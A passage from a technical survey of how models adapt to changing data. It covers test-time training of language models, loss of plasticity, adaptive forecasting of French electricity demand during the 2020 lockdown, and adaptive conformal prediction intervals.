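L(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

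The training algorithm has to trace how a change in W₀ would affect all the later updates. In a small test, Tandon and colleagues removed a transformer's attention, so it could remember earlier tokens only through updates to its weights. Dynamic evaluation then helped only slightly, while the new method did almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

The full-size model uses attention over the last 8,000 tokens and updates its weights after every 1,000. It changes weights only in the last quarter of its layers, which also contain a fixed set of weights to protect what the model learned in training. With 760 million parameters and 8,000-token inputs, the method reduced the loss from 4.08 to 4.05 bits per token. With 3 billion parameters, it also did better than full attention on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest ones 2.7 times as fast. Training was 3.4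 times slower than with full attention on 8,000-token inputs, the length used for most of the training, and 1.2 times faster on 128,000-token inputs.

The updates store a compressed version of the text, leaving out details that seem unimportant. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of other text, their model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention.

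The model already outperformed full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so some of the improvement doesn't come from adaptation. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialise in the beginning of a text because the updated weights will handle the rest. The long-input tests used held-out books from the same collection as the final training data, so they don't measure how fast the method recovers when a source changes.

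Later work tries to make the updates more useful or reduce the computation they need. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) processes the whole input once, stores the results, and then trains only the weights that control what the model looks up. This avoids processing the full input again at every step. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains on the input by predicting the next token, whereas earlier methods used a substitute target inside the network. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions about earlier text during training, so that the model learns to store what it will need later.

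### Loss of plasticity

Repeated updates are useful only if the network can still learn. Dohare and colleagues found that standard networks gradually lose this ability when they train on a long series of tasks. This problem, known as loss of plasticity, is different from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then two others, and so on for thousands of pairs. It reached up to 88% accuracy on the early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five added at a time and training continuing on the earlier ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same objects. It began to fall behind after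 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs.

The third experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk again whenever the friction of the floor changed. A standard learning algorithm did worse after each change. Its performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant, so the problem does not require a changing environment. However, the robot's behaviour changes what it experiences, so its data were not stationary even then.

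As the networks lost plasticity, many of their units became inactive and their weights tended to grow. Dohare and colleagues reduced this loss of plasticity by pulling all weights towards zero during training, with or without adding small random changes to them. Their own method, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of little-used units at each step. It completely removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment.

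In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) object that most such experiments switch tasks abruptly. They assigned random labels to images of handwritten digits and drew new labels for each task. With abrupt switches, a network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When the labels changed in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for most of the test. Mixing growing amounts of the new task into the old one had a similar effect on a small transformer trained on artificial text.

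Liu and Mou also prove that a network can keep up with a changing solution if each change is small enough. They assume that every new task is a slightly distorted version of the last, which may not be true of events in the news. Still, the shift in web data from month to month is closer to gradual change than to random new labels.

### Plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters on natural text. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

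All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The largest first improved by more than 1.5%, because knowledge of other languages helped. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the decline begins after

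1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, for a model with P parameters outside its vocabulary table. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a start at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion, although both are far beyond the sizes tested.

Other results fit these predictions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) found that models with a billion parameters became worse at learning new tasks after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent decline after the same amount. The TiC-LM runs ended at 440 billion tokens, about a tenth of the predicted limit for 3 billion parameters, so their success doesn't rule out problems with longer training. In Öncel and colleagues' test, the models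 with the most initial training generally gained least from new data, but the six models also differed in design and data, so this is weak evidence for loss of plasticity.

Gradual change may not prevent language models from losing some of their ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, which is a stationary source, and these models also became slower to learn Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens with the mixture and after 320 billion with the cycle. Abrupt changes therefore seem to speed up the loss without being its only cause.

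*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that widening networks for simple image tasks reduced the loss of plasticity but never eliminated it. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, is an alternative that takes little extra computation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) as finding that it helps a language model learn later, even though it raises the model's loss during the original training.

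Resetting all of a model's weights removes any loss of plasticity but also erases everything the model has learned. In continued training of language models, *FIRE* (2026) found that a full reset gave worse results than no reset, even after the original model had become slower to learn. A partial reset designed to preserve what the model had learned did well, including on the model with the longest original training.

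## Field records of forecasters in changed conditions

When France went into lockdown in March 2020, electricity demand fell sharply. EDF, the main French electricity provider, relies on a type of model whose forecasts are usually wrong by about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown the error rose to about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, who all worked in EDF's research department, used the records to test how much adaptive versions of the model would have helped (*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, 2020).

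### Electricity demand during the French lockdown

The model is a generalised additive model, which predicts demand as a sum of separate effects:

demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + noise

The inputs x include the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. Obst and colleagues fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

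The frozen version keeps all these effects fixed. It still responds partly to new conditions because its inputs include recent demand, much as a frozen language model adapts to its context. But it had learned how demand normally changes from one day of the week to the next, and that pattern no longer held during the lockdown, when every day came to resemble a Saturday.

A few days of data are too few to estimate all the effects again. Obst and colleagues therefore kept the shape of each effect and let only its size change, through a vector of multipliers θ:

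demand on day t = θₜ · f(xₜ) + noise

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + random step

A Kalman filter estimates the multipliers. After each day, it corrects them in proportion to the forecast error:

new θ = old θ + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

The gain depends on how uncertain the current estimate is and on the assumed variance of the random steps. In the simplest model, which has one constant effect, if the variance is zero, the gain after t days is about 1/t and the estimate is close to a plain average of all past data. If the variance is a positive constant, the gain settles at a fixed value, which gives the exponential smoothing rule that many compressors use.

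Obst and colleagues call these settings static and dynamic. They also tried adding a large variance once, at the start of the lockdown. With one constant effect and 1,000 days of data, this raises the static filter's next gain from about 0.001 to about 0.5. The filter then adapts almost as fast as it would after a restart, but it starts from the old estimate.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

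| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen additive model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Static filter with added variance | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Dynamic filter with added variance | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

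The static filter hardly helped because seven years of old data outweighed the new. The dynamic filter did better than the frozen model even before the lockdown, so adapting did not visibly reduce accuracy in ordinary months. Adding variance at the right moment helped most. Even so, the lowest error in the first month of the lockdown was twice the error before it.

The comparison between methods is fairly reliable, since all of them were tested on the same days. The results probably overstate the accuracy a forecaster could have achieved at the time, because Obst and colleagues ran the test afterwards, with observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts. They also set the date of the break by hand to 16 March, the day before the official lockdown, because demand had already changed by then. Nobody knows the lowest error any method could have reached. The study also has no ordinary spring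 for comparison, so some of the increase in error could be seasonal, although seasonal change alone is unlikely to have more than tripled it.

### Combining the forecasts

The weighted combination used twelve forecasts. An online algorithm adjusted their weights according to past errors, as in the methods for switching between experts. One of the twelve treated every day as a Saturday. Its error in the first month was 6.09%, worse than the frozen model's, but including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54% because it underestimated demand while the others mostly overestimated it.

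An average of numerical forecasts, unlike a Bayesian mixture of probabilities, can beat each of its members if their errors have opposite signs, as happened here. Once the other models adapted, the Saturday forecast was no longer useful, and in the last period the combination did slightly better without it (1.44% instead of 1.49%).

Another forecast drew on Italy, where lockdown had begun a week earlier. Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed, scaled those changes to French demand, and applied them to the French model. On the first two days, the forecast's root mean squared error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the frozen model and 2,674 for the dynamic filter with added variance. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and in the last period the forecast's error was 6.09%, almost twice the frozen model's.

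### Giving a pretrained model the date of a change

Forecasters often know when a change will come but not what effect it will have. Dudley and colleagues tested whether knowing the date alone helps a pretrained model. They used TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, without changing its weights. They also trained transformers on artificial regressions with one change point.

One test used infectious disease data from Thailand between 1980 and 2021. Each sequence covered 30 time steps around a change in government policy. The model predicted the next three values of a sequence from its earlier values and from other such sequences given as examples. In every version, the inputs also indicated whether the policy was expected to raise or lower the number of cases. Some versions added each time step's position relative to the date of the change.

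Knowing the date of the change reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made just before the change about the period after it. This advantage faded as the change became visible in the new data, so the 25% figure does not apply to the whole sequence.

The other test concerned the US central bank's interest-rate announcements. The model predicted the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 share index, although Dudley and colleagues describe the task as volatility forecasting. Its inputs included the last ten values and, in some versions, the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement. For both series, the error was lowest with the plain number of days, slightly higher with a wave-like encoding of it, and highest with neither. These errors are averages over all days, so they don't show whether the improvement came around the announcements.

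### Adaptive conformal inference

A forecaster can also correct its stated uncertainty without changing its forecasts. Suppose someone encodes French electricity demand with a normal distribution centred on the frozen model's forecast. The model's typical error was 1,085 megawatts before the lockdown and 2,961 during the first month. If the distribution keeps its old width, each reading takes about 4.7 bits more than before. If the width grows to match the new errors, the increase is only about 1.4 bits.

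Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals for any forecaster. For a 90% interval, it uses the sizes of past errors to find the width that would have contained 90% of past outcomes. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, is guaranteed if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in the source breaks this condition.

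Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a feedback rule. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and let αₜ be the rate used to set the width at time t. After each outcome, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 0.1005, which narrows the interval slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss.

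The long-run miss rate approaches α on any sequence of data whatsoever, because αₜ can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite, so the next outcome can't be a miss and αₜ rises. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜ₊₁ at the end) / γ

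where the second term in the brackets is the value of αₜ after the last update. The right-hand side is bounded, so the miss rate differs from α by at most a constant divided by T. With α and α₁ both at 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the difference is at most 181/T. This guarantees a miss rate between 8.2% and 11.8% after 10,000 steps, but after 1,000 steps it allows anything up to 28%.

### Coverage without sharper forecasts

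Adaptive conformal inference leaves the forecasts unchanged, and its guarantee does not limit the width of the intervals. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, point out that anyone can achieve exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference can come close to doing this. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, applied it to Amazon's share price with γ = 0.1. Coverage stayed very close to the target, but the method often returned infinite intervals.

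Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the forecaster on recent data to get narrower intervals. In their test on share-price volatility, they refitted the model every day to the last 1,250 trading days. Intervals without the feedback rule failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals kept coverage near 90%. Gibbs and Candès tested 12 stocks and showed four in the main text, chosen because the non-adaptive intervals had clearly failed on them. The adaptive method did well on all 12, but the four examples make non-adaptive failures look more common than they were.

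### Later versions

With a large γ, the rule reacts quickly but the interval widths become unstable, so several later methods avoid choosing a single value. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) introduced AgACI in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*. It runs the rule with several values of γ and combines the resulting intervals with expert weights. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), combines the values of αₜ instead.

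Angelopoulos and colleagues adjust the width of the prediction interval directly, which avoids infinite intervals after a run of misses. They also add a correction for the accumulated coverage error and a second model that predicts the next errors. They tested the full method on the official US four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In California, the official 80% intervals contained two of ten weekly outcomes in the winter of 2020–21, and the corrected ones contained seven. These ten weeks were an especially bad stretch in a two-year record. The second model could learn from errors in other states, where the wave came at about the same time.

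*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) tests for drift by comparing coverage with its target over many blocks of time. A test on a single block can miss drift that goes back and forth, because periods of high and low coverage cancel out.

Strict control of long-run coverage makes coverage at individual steps less accurate when the data source is stable. Perfect 90% intervals miss 10% of outcomes on average, but the number of misses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 300 over a million steps. With γ = 0.005, the feedback rule always keeps the number within 181 of its target, so it must sometimes widen or narrow good intervals just to offset past luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a suitable method can avoid this loss, up to a constant factor, if the permitted deviation in the number of misses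 grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. Any tighter guarantee makes the loss unavoidable.

### Electricity prices and announced changes

Dutot and colleagues tested several of these methods on French electricity prices in 2020 and 2021. From September 2021, prices became much higher and more volatile, and fuel prices became more useful for predicting them. After that, none of the basic forecasting methods reached its target coverage, even with regular retraining on recent data. AgACI came closer but still fell short. Combining the AgACI versions of several models improved coverage further. A simple average had similar coverage but wider intervals.

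Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied nine changes that power markets or a central bank announced in advance. The largest followed Australia's move to five-minute electricity settlement in October 2021. A 90% interval based on earlier errors and then held fixed covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Those days include the 2022 energy crisis, and Li does not compare the market with one that kept its old rule, so the new rule may not be the main cause.

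Li also tested restarting the interval at the announced date, using only the errors since then. In simulations with a large change, coverage at the 50th forecast was on average 3.5 percentage points from the target, compared with 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods that did not use the date. On real data, the restart did not beat adaptive conformal inference:

| Change | Forecast | Restarted interval | Adaptive conformal inference |
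|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity market reform, December 2025 | 50th day | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 38 US interest-rate decisions | 10th day | 12.8 | 8.8 |

The figures are average distances from 90% coverage, in percentage points. The difference in Texas could be due to chance, but the one after interest-rate decisions was statistically significant. Those decisions usually changed the errors only a little, so discarding the old errors did more harm than good. Dudley and colleagues had also used the dates of interest-rate announcements, but as an additional input, without discarding any data.

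In Australia, every method was still at least 45 points from the target at the 50th forecast. Li measures this distance against all later errors in the record. The result therefore suggests that prices kept changing long after the announced date, and a restart can't prepare a forecaster for those later changes.

Intervals with a long-run miss rate of 10% can be too wide for half the year and too narrow for the other half, so the next interval doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The long-run rate may be enough for an auditor reviewing a finished quarter, but a trader placing tomorrow's bid could still be relying on an interval that is too narrow.

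Dramatic failures, such as the one during the French lockdown, are more likely to be studied and published than uneventful changes. Of Li's nine cases, only the Australian change was large enough for the test to detect a benefit from a version of adaptive conformal inference restarted at the announced date.

### Ageing without an abrupt change

Frozen models can also get worse without an abrupt change in the data. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, excluding datasets with abrupt changes. The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments for each combination of model and dataset. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data, tested the frozen model after a random delay, and divided its error by the error at the time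 of training.

Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models deteriorated gradually, while others worked well for a year or more and then failed quickly. In some, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew. In others, errors rose and fell over the year, and this pattern was stronger in a neural network trained on three months of weather data than in one trained on a full year.

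The 91% is not an estimate of how many models in use deteriorate, because Vela and colleagues simulated the deployments on past data and kept only combinations that predicted well at first. The datasets also overlap in subject, since 15 of the 32 are about flight delays at US airports and 11 are about share prices.

A frozen model makes the same prediction from the same inputs on every date, so its average error can rise only if the inputs, or their relation to the outcome, differ from those in the training year. Such a difference may not show in a graph of the outcome alone. Vela and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the causes of ageing lie in the models rather than the data, partly because two models can age very differently on the same dataset. On one weather dataset, a neural network deteriorated sharply after a year while a linear model remained accurate. The choice of model affects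 how much the error rises when the data change.
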